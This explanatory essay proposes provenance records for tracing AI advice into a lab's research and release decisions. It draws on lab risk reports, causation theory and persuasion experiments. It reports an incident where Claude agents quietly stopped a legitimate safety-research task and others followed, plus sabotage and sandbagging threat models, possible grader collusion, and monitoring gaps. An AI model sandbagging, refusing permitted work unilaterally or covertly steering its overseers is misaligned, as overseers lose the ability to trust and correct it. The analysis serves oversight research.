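# Tracing AI conversations into an AI lab's research priorities and safety decisions

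## How AI advice reaches a lab's decisions and why anyone would trace it

Labs that develop the most capable AI models also use those models in their own work. Staff ask a model which research idea looks promising, what a surprising test result means or how to word a memo, and the answers can influence decisions about what the lab builds and releases. A decision-provenance record links a decision to the documents, people and AI conversations that contributed to it. An auditor could use such records to trace a decision, such as a model release, back to the advice behind it. The auditor could also compare many decisions to check for systematic influence, meaning that one model's advice moved many of them in the same direction, whether or not anyone intended it. The records would draw on conversation logs, which store the prompts and replies exchanged between staff and models, along with the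 time, user and model version. No lab has publicly described running such a system.

### How a lab decides

The relevant decisions are what to research and whether a model is safe to release. Research ideas compete for staff time and computing power. Typically, someone proposes a project, runs a few small experiments and writes up the results. A research lead then decides whether the work deserves more people and chips.

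Release decisions leave more written records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes how the company assessed Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Staff tested the model for dangerous abilities and for misalignment (pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend). They ran automated audits of its behaviour, and researchers who study models' internal workings spent several person-weeks on open-ended investigation. Anthropic's staff got the model before customers did. The company publishes its test results in a "system card" at each release, and every three to six months it writes a Risk Report on the danger from all its models together. By August 2026 it also held a review before a new model went into wide internal use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on that month's report, describes this earlier review as much shorter and mostly made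 up of discussions among key stakeholders.

Human opinion carries a lot of weight in safety decisions, and more as automated tests become less informative. Opus 4.6 scored so high on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that the tests no longer helped to rule anything out. The company's finding that the model fell short of the relevant danger threshold therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them believed that better tooling could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its size and framing. The staff surveyed also work with the model every day, which may have shaped their opinions of it.

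AI advice can enter at any of these steps. Suppose a researcher gets an odd result on a safety test and asks a model what might explain it. The model lists four possible causes, starting with a bug in the test. The researcher looks for a bug, finds and fixes one, and writes in a memo that the problem was technical. A manager who never saw the conversation reads the memo, which doesn't mention it, and approves the release. The advice may have been excellent, but nobody can later check what would have happened if the model had listed a different cause first.

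### Influence over decisions as a named risk

Anthropic already treats this sort of influence as a hazard to some extent. Its February report defines sabotage as a model using its access within an organisation to exploit, manipulate or tamper with the organisation's systems or decision-making, in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. The definition covers accidents as well as hidden aims, and Anthropic gives the example of a model that alters the results of safety research "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals".

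The company then examines eight pathways to harm, including "decision sabotage" within major governments. In this pathway, a model has the opportunity to shape the information and ideas that reach important decision-makers, and its output steers government action towards the model's own interests. Anthropic expects that this would take many interactions with officials and their advisers, none blatant enough to raise concern. It rates monitoring as only a weak protection. Its confidence comes mainly from finding no sign that the model has such aims, and to a lesser degree from the fact that governments are slow to adopt new technology.

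There is no such pathway for a lab's own managers. The closest is what Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor work on safety research in many small ways. Anthropic's examples include suggesting unpromising lines of work and giving wrong answers to questions on which staff would normally rely on the model's opinion. Both are bad advice to a lab, but Anthropic measures the harm by how much research slows down. It estimates that selective sandbagging would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time it takes to implement a given experiment or safeguard. That measure would not capture advice that redirected research to different projects without slowing it.

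Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 keeps to the same pathways. The list Mowshowitz reproduces from it still includes undermining decisions within major governments, and still has no entry for the lab's own choice of projects or releases. The broad definition from February would cover those choices, but the worked-out cases omit them. The omission is strange because Anthropic itself argued in February that a substantial fraction of the total sabotage risk comes from its own use of its models, since that is where they get the most powerful access earliest.

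### The case for tracing

The argument for keeping decision-provenance records at a lab has five premises:

1. AI advice reaches consequential decisions.
2. A consistent lean in one model's advice could shift the outcomes of those decisions.
3. A reviewer who sees one conversation at a time would miss the lean.
4. Linked records would reveal it.
5. The benefit is worth the cost.

All five have to hold. Someone could agree that AI advice is everywhere in a lab and that reviewers miss drift in that advice, but still reject tracing because the records would have too many gaps or because staff would hate it.

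The lean can be mild rather than sinister, as in two examples from Anthropic's February report. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, modestly favoured its own outputs when grading them on ambiguous questions of quality, though Opus 4.6 showed effectively no such bias. Anthropic also reports, as an anecdote, that its models tended to express a more positive view of Anthropic than of rival labs in automated audits. Experiments on unnoticed influence could test whether leans of this size change what people decide. Whether they would show up in the records depends on how complete the records are. There is already a fair amount of evidence on how far AI advice reaches into a lab's decisions, and on how much a reviewer can see from single conversations.

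### How heavily labs use their own models

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and held 53 interviews, and the study came out that December. Staff reported using Claude in 60% of their work, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*. The figure a year earlier was 28%, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025). These are people's estimates of their own habits, so the exact numbers may be off, but the upward trend is credible.

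AI use has deepened since. In August 2026, Anthropic reported heavy internal use of two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2", for coding and agentic work (multi-step tasks done with little supervision), according to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, and that it was less sure of this than before, according to Webull. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

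Other companies do this too. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the nonprofit METR assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined whether agents could start operating without their developers' permission. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report, the assessment did not cover indirect undermining of human control.

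Most of this evidence is about coding, though, and a researcher who has Claude write a script is delegating a task, not asking what to believe. Cases where the model's output is itself a judgement are more informative. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, staff used the model to debug the infrastructure that evaluated it. This kind of debugging involves deciding whether a low score comes from the model or from a fault in the test, so a model that helps with that decision can influence its own scores.

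Claude models also served as graders, monitors and scorers throughout the training and evaluation of Opus 4.6. Anthropic considered whether the graders might cooperate with the model under test to hide evidence of misalignment, and judged this unlikely. For the most important uses, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts by hand and saw no warning signs of deliberate tampering. They chose a substantial minority of these transcripts by methods that did not depend on the graders' scores. They checked other uses less, and on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, they read only a small handful of the model-graded transcripts.

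By August the models' advice had become worth listening to. Mowshowitz describes a test called CoBench, which Anthropic built from problems its staff had already solved. A model has to find the root cause of each problem, and the test excludes those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could reliably diagnose. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8%. Anthropic estimates that a model able to fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%. A researcher who asks a model like Model 2 what went wrong with an experiment has good reason to take the answer seriously, and for the same reason would be likely to accept a slanted one.

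The August report includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which a Claude model comments on Anthropic's argument that its Claude models pose little danger. According to Mowshowitz, one comment raised the worry that a safety test loses value once developers know what it will measure. Readers can see this advice in the report, but they would find no similar record of advice that a staff member took from an AI in a private chat while drafting it.

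Against this, staff whom Anthropic surveyed in February said that Opus 4.6 was poor at understanding organisational priorities when making trade-offs and lacked taste in finding simple solutions. A research lead who agreed would be unlikely to let it pick projects. Anthropic also said that Claude did not commonly carry out any critical part of its research without frequent human participation and review. But advice can still have influence, because a person asks for it, reads it and acts on it. On balance, there is strong evidence that AI output feeds into the safety findings behind releases. The evidence that it affects the choice of research projects is weaker, and that claim is an inference from how widely staff use the models for everything else.

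### What a reviewer of single conversations can see

In its February report, Anthropic says it expects researchers to notice sabotage fairly well when they work interactively with the model and can see each tool call and its output. It expects monitoring to be less effective when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but one plausible reason is that another engineer can check code by running and reading it, while a suggested hypothesis is one of many that a sensible colleague might have offered, so there is often nothing in it to flag.

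If two kinds of project are equally good, an even-handed adviser would recommend the first kind 50% of the time. Suppose a model recommends it 60% of the time. A single recommendation of the first kind is only 1.2 times as likely to come from this model as from the even-handed adviser (0.6 divided by 0.5), which is almost no evidence of bias, however carefully a reviewer reads it. A reviewer can detect the bias only by comparing many recommendations.

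Reviewers will not see most of the conversations. The August report, as Mowshowitz quotes it, describes automated monitors that concentrate on agents. They cover the most common agent software thoroughly and take a 25% sample of certain exchanges in which a tool call might have an impact. Ordinary question-and-answer use gets far less coverage. Anthropic samples 0.02% of all traffic as a backstop, but not consistently, and it excludes some non-coding use from this monitoring, although it logs most of that traffic. At that rate, a monitor would pick up one plain advice conversation in 5,000 and, if the sampling is independent, both conversations in a related pair once in 25 million. Filters then reduce the flagged material to about 50 agent runs a week, which researchers read by hand. Mowshowitz complains that steps without tool calls go unchecked, so a model trying to persuade its user would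 presumably escape notice.

Outside reviewers can be even further from the conversations. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report.

Anthropic has a reply to part of this. It thinks a model that sandbagged regularly and on purpose would fairly likely discuss its intentions in its written reasoning, often enough for users or monitors to catch it. One revealing transcript would then provide as much evidence as a hundred bland ones. The company concedes an exception when the motive and method are both obvious from the context, because the model then has no need to reason about them in writing. The reply also doesn't apply to a bias the model absorbed in training, since the model would have no intention to write down.

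*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the safety failures in the August report, describes an incident that shows both sides of this. Anthropic had set several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless to monitors but makes a model misaligned, which is legitimate safety research. The agents shared a notebook, and an automated system scored their output. One agent raised a concern in its reasoning that the task amounted to evading safety monitoring. It stopped looking for new techniques, kept polishing old ones and recorded this choice in the notebook. Other agents followed its example. The scores looked normal for three days, until someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook.

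The researchers missed a shift across several agents because they were watching scores and summaries, which only partly supports the third premise. The first agent had written down its reasons, so a reviewer who happened to open that one transcript would have caught the problem on the first day. The agents were also producing datasets rather than giving advice. The pattern became visible in a shared notebook that recorded several agents' choices side by side, and staff who ask a model for advice in separate private chats have no such record.

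Anthropic plans to centralise logs of all critical AI development activity and have AI search them for security threats and concerning behaviour by people or models. This would bring many of the conversations into one place, but the logs alone would not link a chat to a memo that later borrowed from it.

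## What it means for a conversation to have informed a decision

Suppose A, a research manager at a lab, asks an AI model which safety projects to cut. The model ranks interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, lowest. A mentions the ranking to a colleague, B, over lunch. B later writes a staffing memo without using AI, and a committee that reads the memo moves 6 of the lab's 20 interpretability researchers to other work. Whether the conversation informed the decision depends on what "informed" means.

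### Exposure, uptake and difference-making

The weakest sense is exposure, which means that a decision-maker, or someone advising one, saw the AI's output. If A saw the AI's ranking and advised B, who advised the committee, there was exposure even if no committee member opened the chat.

Uptake is stronger, and means that content from the output entered the reasoning or documents behind the decision. If B argues in a memo for cutting interpretability because A called it the weakest project, that is uptake, even if B doesn't know where A got the idea.

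Difference-making is stronger still. It means that the decision would have been different, or less likely, had the AI's advice been different or absent.

Exposure can occur without uptake, as when A reads the ranking, finds it silly and talks to B about something else. Even if B's memo repeats the ranking, this uptake may make no difference, for instance because the committee has already lost the money for six interpretability posts. A conversation log can show that A was exposed, and comparing the log with the memo can provide evidence of uptake. Difference-making is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened without the conversation.

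### Measuring the difference advice makes

Difference-making comes in degrees, which a subtraction can express:

P(decision | advice given) − P(decision | other or no advice)

P stands for probability. Suppose a committee in this position would make the cut 70% of the time if the model ranked interpretability lowest, and 50% of the time if A had never asked. The advice then raises the probability of a cut by 20 percentage points. Across 100 such committees, it would lead to about 20 extra cuts, but nobody could identify which ones.

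The idea is close to that of the philosopher David Lewis, who described a cause as something that makes a difference from what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out Lewis's version for events that involve chance, in which one event depends on an earlier one if the later event's chance would have been much lower without the earlier one. Lewis's comparison keeps the past as it was and changes only the supposed cause. The second term of the subtraction should likewise be the chance of a cut given the same past but no AI advice. The rate of cuts among committees that happened to get no AI advice is a different quantity, because staff may ask a model about cuts mainly when a project is already in trouble. Cuts would then tend to follow advice even if nobody listened to it.

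An auditor can't learn that second term from the log of a single decision, because the prompt, the ranking, the memo and the minutes all come from the case in which A got the advice. They are little help with the first term either, since one outcome is little evidence about a probability. An auditor could put A's prompt to another model to find out what other advice A might have received, but couldn't rerun the lunch and the meeting. The auditor can instead estimate the second term from many decisions, though this has problems of its own.

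The phrase "other or no advice" also covers two different comparisons. Suppose the probability of a cut would have been 30% if the model had ranked interpretability highest. The actual ranking then made a difference of 40 points compared with the opposite ranking, but only 20 compared with no advice. "Contrastive" accounts of causation include the alternative in the definition of a cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill from an allergy. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving empty-handed, but not compared with paying for it. For an auditor who suspects that one model leans against interpretability, the useful comparison is with an even-handed adviser, because a comparison with no advice would mix the effect of the lean with the effect of asking anyone.

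### If the committee would have made the cut anyway

Suppose the lab's research director had drafted a memo proposing the same cut, then dropped it after seeing B's memo. Without A's chat, the director's memo would have gone to the committee and the same six people would have moved. The chat was clearly part of how the outcome came about, even though it made no difference to what the outcome was.

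Lewis addressed this kind of case with an example of two assassins. One shoots a dictator, and the other, who was ready to fire, sees this and holds back. The dictator would have died even if the first assassin had decided not to shoot, because the second would have fired instead. But once the bullet is in mid-air, the second assassin has stood down, so the death depends on the bullet, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. Lewis counted any such chain of dependence as causation. By the same reasoning, the ranking led to the lunch remark, the remark to the memo and the memo to the cut, because the director had already dropped the rival draft when the committee met.

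The chain breaks if the director sends the rival memo anyway and it sits unread in the chair's inbox during the vote. The committee has B's memo in front of it, but the cut no longer depends on that memo, because without it the committee would have opened the rival one. In the standard example of this problem, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had been. Lewis's original theory cannot explain why Suzy's throw was the cause.

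Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a solution, which *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later simplified. An investigator may hold other facts at their actual values and then check whether the outcome still happens without the supposed cause. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that fact held fixed, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause. No choice of fixed facts gives the same result for Billy's throw. In the lab, the investigator holds fixed the fact that nobody read the director's memo before the vote. The cut then does not happen without B's memo, so B's memo was a cause.

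Lawyers have a rival approach, the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Richard Wright developed it from work by H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré, and Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, called his analysis the most influential recent work on the subject. Under this test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result but would not have been sufficient without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test never defines "sufficient". In one of Wright's examples, Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots Pamela dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking look sufficient for death, which would make Claire's poison a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison took effect. Halpern answers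 that adding this condition makes the set no more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way. The director's unread memo raises the same difficulty, and the Halpern-Pearl method handles it better.

Records can be useful even when they can't show whether a model's advice made a difference to a decision. Minutes and drafts can show which memo the committee read, so an auditor could say that the advice was part of the process that led to the decision without claiming that it changed the result. But this wouldn't be enough to show that a model is steering the lab somewhere it would not otherwise go.

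### If two models gave the same advice

Suppose A consulted two different models, both ranked interpretability lowest, and either answer alone would have prompted the remark to B. Removing either answer would have changed nothing, so by the simple test neither made a difference. Lewis thought cases like this produce no clear judgement and so should not be used to test a theory. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, argues that the simple test is inadequate as the only test of causation. Under NESS, each model's advice is a cause because it belongs to a set of conditions that is sufficient without the other model's advice.

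Halpern and Pearl's definitions give different results in this case. Under the first two versions, each model's advice is a cause. Under the 2015 version, only the two together are a cause, and each is part of a cause, because an investigator may no longer assume that the other model didn't give its answer when it did. Halpern sees merit in both results. The older versions match the intuition that each was a cause, while the newer one distinguishes cases where either factor was enough from cases where both were needed.

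Halpern and Hana Chockler also proposed a way to grade responsibility. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. If two models give the same advice, each gets 1/2. If a committee votes 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any single vote became decisive, so each voter gets 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority gets 1. Halpern calls the formula naive and discusses alternatives, such as giving voters different weights.

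The formula is most useful in the case that matters most to a lab, where many people consult the same model. Suppose all eleven committee members privately ask it, get the same ranking and vote accordingly. Judged alone, each chat has a responsibility of 1/6 and made no difference to the result. But a single change to the model could have changed all eleven answers and reversed the vote, so the model's lean did make a difference. Halpern stresses that verdicts about causation depend on which variables the investigator includes. Here, an investigator would miss the influence by treating each chat as a separate variable instead of treating the model's lean as the variable.

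The choice of variables can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the advice only led A to raise the issue with B instead of C, who would have written the same memo. It would be odd to call the advice a cause of the cut. Yet if an investigator lists "B wrote a memo" and "C wrote a memo" as separate variables, holds fixed that C wrote nothing, and removes the advice, the cut disappears, so the advice counts as a cause. Halpern discusses the same structure using a railway switch that sends a train down one of two tracks that later rejoin, and appeals to what is normal to avoid the wrong answer. Andreas and Guenther (2022) regard this as a problem of principle, because the strategy counterfactual accounts use to handle backup causes gives the wrong results for switches.

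No definition of causation is generally accepted. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) describes the Halpern-Pearl definitions as by far the most influential, counts dozens of papers that try to improve on Pearl's account, and compares twelve formal definitions. NESS also has competing formal versions, and *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) rejects earlier attempts by Halpern and by Alexander Bochman. An auditor can work without a settled definition, but a finding that advice "caused" a decision should state what alternative the advice was compared with and which facts were held fixed.

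### Echoes, omissions and lists of choices

A may have thought interpretability was the weakest project all along. If A's prompt hinted at this and the model agreed, A's opinion caused both the ranking and the remark to B. The text of the memo might match the chat perfectly even if the chat had no influence on it. Lewis's rule about keeping the past fixed gives the right answer here, because if we remove the model's reply but keep A's earlier opinion, A would still have said the same thing at lunch.

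That assumes A would have spoken up without encouragement. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They switched on 32.72% of trials when the AI disagreed and on 0.3% when it agreed. But these figures don't measure confidence, and the AI's agreement could have made A confident enough to turn a private hunch into a recommendation. A log can help identify such agreement if A stated the opinion in the prompt before the model answered, but if A didn't state it, the agreement will look like advice.

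Omissions cause the opposite problem, because they can make a difference to a decision without any uptake. Suppose the model never mentioned an expensive, failing project that any sensible adviser would have proposed cutting first, and the committee would have cut it if anyone had pointed it out. The model's silence made a difference but left no content to take up, so a search for the model's words in the memo would find nothing.

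Many other omissions made the same difference as the model's, including that of every colleague who failed to speak up. Philosophers discuss this problem using an example in which someone's flowers die after neither the gardener nor the Queen waters them. Most people blame only the gardener, whose job it was. Lewis counted both omissions as causes and thought the Queen's was just not worth mentioning. Others think that whether an omission is a cause depends partly on what is normal or expected. Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, insists on separating the factual question of what contributed to a result from the moral or legal question of who should answer for it. That separation suits an audit. Reviewers can treat whether mentioning the project would have changed the cut as a factual question, but they need some standard of a competent answer to judge whether the model should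 have mentioned it, given what A asked for.

In the last of these cases, the model lists four projects that could be cut without recommending any of them. A weighs them and picks interpretability for A's own reasons. A would probably call this an independent decision, and in a sense it was. But A might have chosen differently if the list had left out interpretability, so a list can make a large difference even when the model is neutral about everything on it. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of people writing with an opinionated AI assistant, found that writers moved from retrieving ideas from memory to judging and elaborating on the ideas the AI presented. Although the study was about writing, a manager choosing from a model's list does something similar.

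Lewis's later theory, from 2000, would easily count the list as a cause. Under that theory, one event causes another if small changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. Critics say this counts too many things as causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February affects when the fire happens, but few people would call the rain a cause of the fire. For a lab, the more useful test is whether a different reasonable list would have changed which project lost staff.

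### Informed, mistaken or manipulated

Influence on a decision can be good or bad. A might act on the model's correct output that two projects duplicate each other, or on a false one that a project has produced no results. The advice could change the probability of A's decision by the same amount in both cases, so even a perfect measure of difference-making would not separate good advice from bad.

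Manipulation is harder to define. One definition is influence that bypasses a person's judgement of the reasons, or that works only while the person doesn't see how it works. A model could do this with true statements alone, by describing interpretability's failures at length and its successes in half a sentence. Some people would reserve the word for deliberate influence. A slant the model picked up by accident in training would then be a bias, though its effect on the committee could be the same. A reviewer can check a false statement in a log against the facts, but to notice that true statements were chosen selectively, the reviewer would have to know what a balanced answer looked like. Showing that the slant was deliberate would require evidence about the model itself.

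How much A is to blame is a separate question. Halpern and Chockler define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should expect, given what they believed. By that definition, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing it has a fatal side effect may deserve little blame, but may deserve much more if judged by what the doctor should have known. Likewise, A would deserve more blame for passing on a false claim that A could have caught with two minutes of checking than for missing a subtle slant.

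*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three ways a model might change someone's mind. Informational influence works through new facts or arguments, and is the only one of the three that looks much like being informed. Normative influence works through a wish to meet another's expectations, which might extend to a machine that people regard as an authority. Behavioural influence works by changing what people do, for example by getting them to write down an argument they then come to accept as their own.

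### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote unaided. The rest had a writing assistant, based on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant favour social media for 508 people and oppose it for 491. Another 500 people then labelled the opinion in each sentence.

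People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical one were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Their views also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

That 10-point gap is the subtraction from earlier, measured for a group. The control group supplies the missing term, how people answered without the assistant, and random assignment makes the comparison fair. The researchers also logged every keystroke, suggestion and acceptance, a far more detailed record than a lab is likely to have of its own memos. Even so, they could not tell from one participant's log whether that person would have answered differently without the assistant.

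Few people noticed the assistant's slant. Among those who already agreed with it, 10% judged its suggestions unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. More than half of those who disagreed still found it balanced and reasonable. Only about 34% of those who agreed and 20% of those who disagreed thought it had inspired or changed their argument. An auditor who asked A whether the model had affected the lunch conversation should therefore give little weight to a "no".

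Laziness explains only part of the effect on the writing. The assistant moved posts written in under 160 seconds by 0.38 on a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), and posts written in four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. The assistant also didn't seem to persuade people gradually by argument, since the slant was there from the first sentence. Jakesch and colleagues took this and the low awareness as signs that new information was not the whole explanation, though their experiment could not establish the mechanism.

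Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026 with two experiments on 2,582 people, described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some wrote unaided, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they began. On a five-point scale, those who wrote with the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, so the arguments alone do not explain the shift. This fits behavioural influence better than informational influence.

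About 30% of the people who were offered suggestions accepted none, yet their views shifted too. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the control group is less reliable than comparing whole groups. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant tended to accept fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, self-selection would tend to hide a shift rather than create one. This result makes tracing harder, because a person may take nothing from the AI word for word and still come away with a different opinion.

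The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. The views of people who had AI help moved towards the AI's position, while the control group's did not move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand and telling others straight afterwards did not reduce the shift. Roughly three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

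Warnings have worked elsewhere. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples as diseased or healthy. Messages about possible AI errors reduced the bias people picked up from the AI's recommendations. Warnings may have worked there because each sample had a correct answer that an alert person could look for, whereas an essay on the death penalty has none. Ranking safety projects is more like the essay. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so this explanation is only a guess.

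How far these results apply to a lab is uncertain. The participants were online volunteers. In the 2023 study they earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work, and nothing depended on their opinions. Lab staff have colleagues who argue back, and usually some data. The assistants were also far more slanted than a commercial model is likely to be. In the 2023 study, 86% of full-sentence suggestions backed the intended side. The follow-up measured only short-term effects, and inline suggestions differ from a chat in which someone asks for advice. Expertise might also protect staff. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, raises the objection that participants didn't understand the technology well enough. But telling participants that the assistant was biased, the most useful thing an expert would know, didn't help them.

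Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, now writes down some thoughts before turning to AI, to be sure that the initial idea is human. If A had done the same, a dated note would record what A thought before the model answered, much as the earlier survey did for participants in the second experiment. The note would not record what B or the committee thought. The experiments measured people who used the assistant, while B only heard about the ranking at lunch.

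## What a decision-provenance record contains

A's dated note would be one entry in a longer record. To connect A's chat with the six researchers who moved, the record would also need entries for the lunch, B's memo and the committee's vote, each linked to whatever contributed to it. Computer scientists have a format for such records, but they designed it for software, so a lab would have to extend it to cover conversations between people.

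### From data flows to lunch conversations

In computing, provenance is a record of where data came from and what happened to it. Scientists use it to make their results reproducible. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed using it to hold organisations accountable for automated systems, and gave the idea its name. For example, a sensor might feed a predictive model, whose output goes into a database that another model reads before triggering an action. Different companies may run each part. If the sensor is faulty, the harm may appear several steps away. A record of the data flows would let an investigator trace the harm back to the sensor and find out who was responsible for it.

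A decision-provenance record can come from an application, which logs only what its programmers planned for, or from the platform underneath, which observes the data passing between applications. The platform can capture events the programmers didn't anticipate, but its records are very large and complicated. Singh and colleagues noted that technical means alone may not capture employees' intentions or thoughts, which would need more manual work to record. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) later placed decision provenance within a broader approach called reviewability, which adds organisational records, such as which data a company chose to process and how it assessed security.

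The method works well when software makes the decision. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis et al., 2022) uses provenance records to generate explanations of credit card refusals and school place allocations. The system holds the parents' preferences and the schools' ranking criteria, which determine each school place, so it can show parents why their child did not get their first choice.

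The cut to interpretability is different because a remark over lunch leaves no trace. A transfer between programs can leave one without anyone making an effort, since one program has to send data for another to receive it. A file also usually arrives unchanged, but A might pass on the ranking without its reasons or mix it with A's own opinion, and B might hear the ranking and ignore it. A lab's record would therefore have to combine machine logs with people's reports, and show which is which.

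### The W3C PROV model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a standards body, publishes a general format for provenance called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a car or an idea, so the ranking in A's head at lunch counts as one. An activity, such as a chat or a meeting, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. A record can therefore list the model as an agent while leaving open whether a model can be blamed.

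Five relations do most of the work:

- **wasGeneratedBy** connects an entity to the activity that produced it.
- **used** connects an activity to an entity that it drew on.
- **wasDerivedFrom** connects an entity to an earlier one that it transforms, updates or builds on.
- **wasAttributedTo** connects an entity to the agent responsible for it.
- **wasInformedBy** connects two activities when one used something that the other produced, even if the record doesn't identify what. In one of W3C's examples, a driver pays a fine because of traffic enforcement, and the record leaves out the ticket.

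W3C illustrates the difference between use and derivation with an artist who mixes some paint while working on a picture but never applies it. The picture doesn't derive from that paint. Derivation also requires some influence, and PROV does not specify how to establish that influence.

A "used" link is close to exposure, and a wasDerivedFrom link is close to uptake. Nothing in PROV corresponds to difference-making, not even wasInfluencedBy. That relation follows automatically from any of the five above, so it would hold even if A had read the ranking and dismissed it.

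### The interpretability cut as a graph

In PROV, the running example is a graph, a set of items joined by links. The later item comes first in each link, so an auditor reading from left to right goes back in time.

| Link | Meaning | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| wasGeneratedBy(decision, meeting) | The committee's meeting produced the cut | Minutes |
| used(meeting, memo) | The committee read the memo | Minutes |
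| wasDerivedFrom(decision, memo) | The committee acted on the memo | Minutes, if they give reasons |
| wasAttributedTo(memo, B) | B wrote the memo | Document system |
| wasGeneratedBy(memo, writing) | B's writing session produced the memo | Document system |
| wasInformedBy(writing, lunch) | B used something from the lunch | B |
| wasDerivedFrom(memo, remark) | B's argument built on A's remark | B |
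| wasDerivedFrom(remark, ranking) | A's remark repeated the ranking | A |
| wasInformedBy(lunch, chat) | A brought something from the chat to lunch | A |
| wasGeneratedBy(ranking, chat) | The chat produced the ranking | Conversation log |
| wasAttributedTo(ranking, model) | The model wrote the ranking | Conversation log |

Behind each item, the record needs enough detail for someone who wasn't there:

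- **For a conversation:** the exact model version, the prompt, the full reply, the time and the person. It should also include any hidden instructions, since those were what slanted the writing assistants in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.
- **For a document:** the author, and each saved version with its time.
- **For a decision:** the outcome, the date, the documents in front of the decision-makers, and the decision owner, meaning the person who answers for it.
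- **For a link:** its type, who or what added it, and when.

The record includes the model version because an auditor looking for bias needs to know which decisions the same model could have affected. It also includes document versions, which can rule out links between a chat and a decision. If B proposed the cut in a draft saved on Monday, and A first asked the model on Tuesday, the proposal in the draft can't have come from the chat. W3C requires a source to exist before anything derived from it, and software can flag a record that breaks this rule.

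The author of a link matters because people will disagree. PROV allows a "bundle", a named set of statements with its own provenance. A's account of the lunch could be one bundle and B's another, so if A recalls mentioning the model while B recalls only A's opinion, the auditor can see both accounts.

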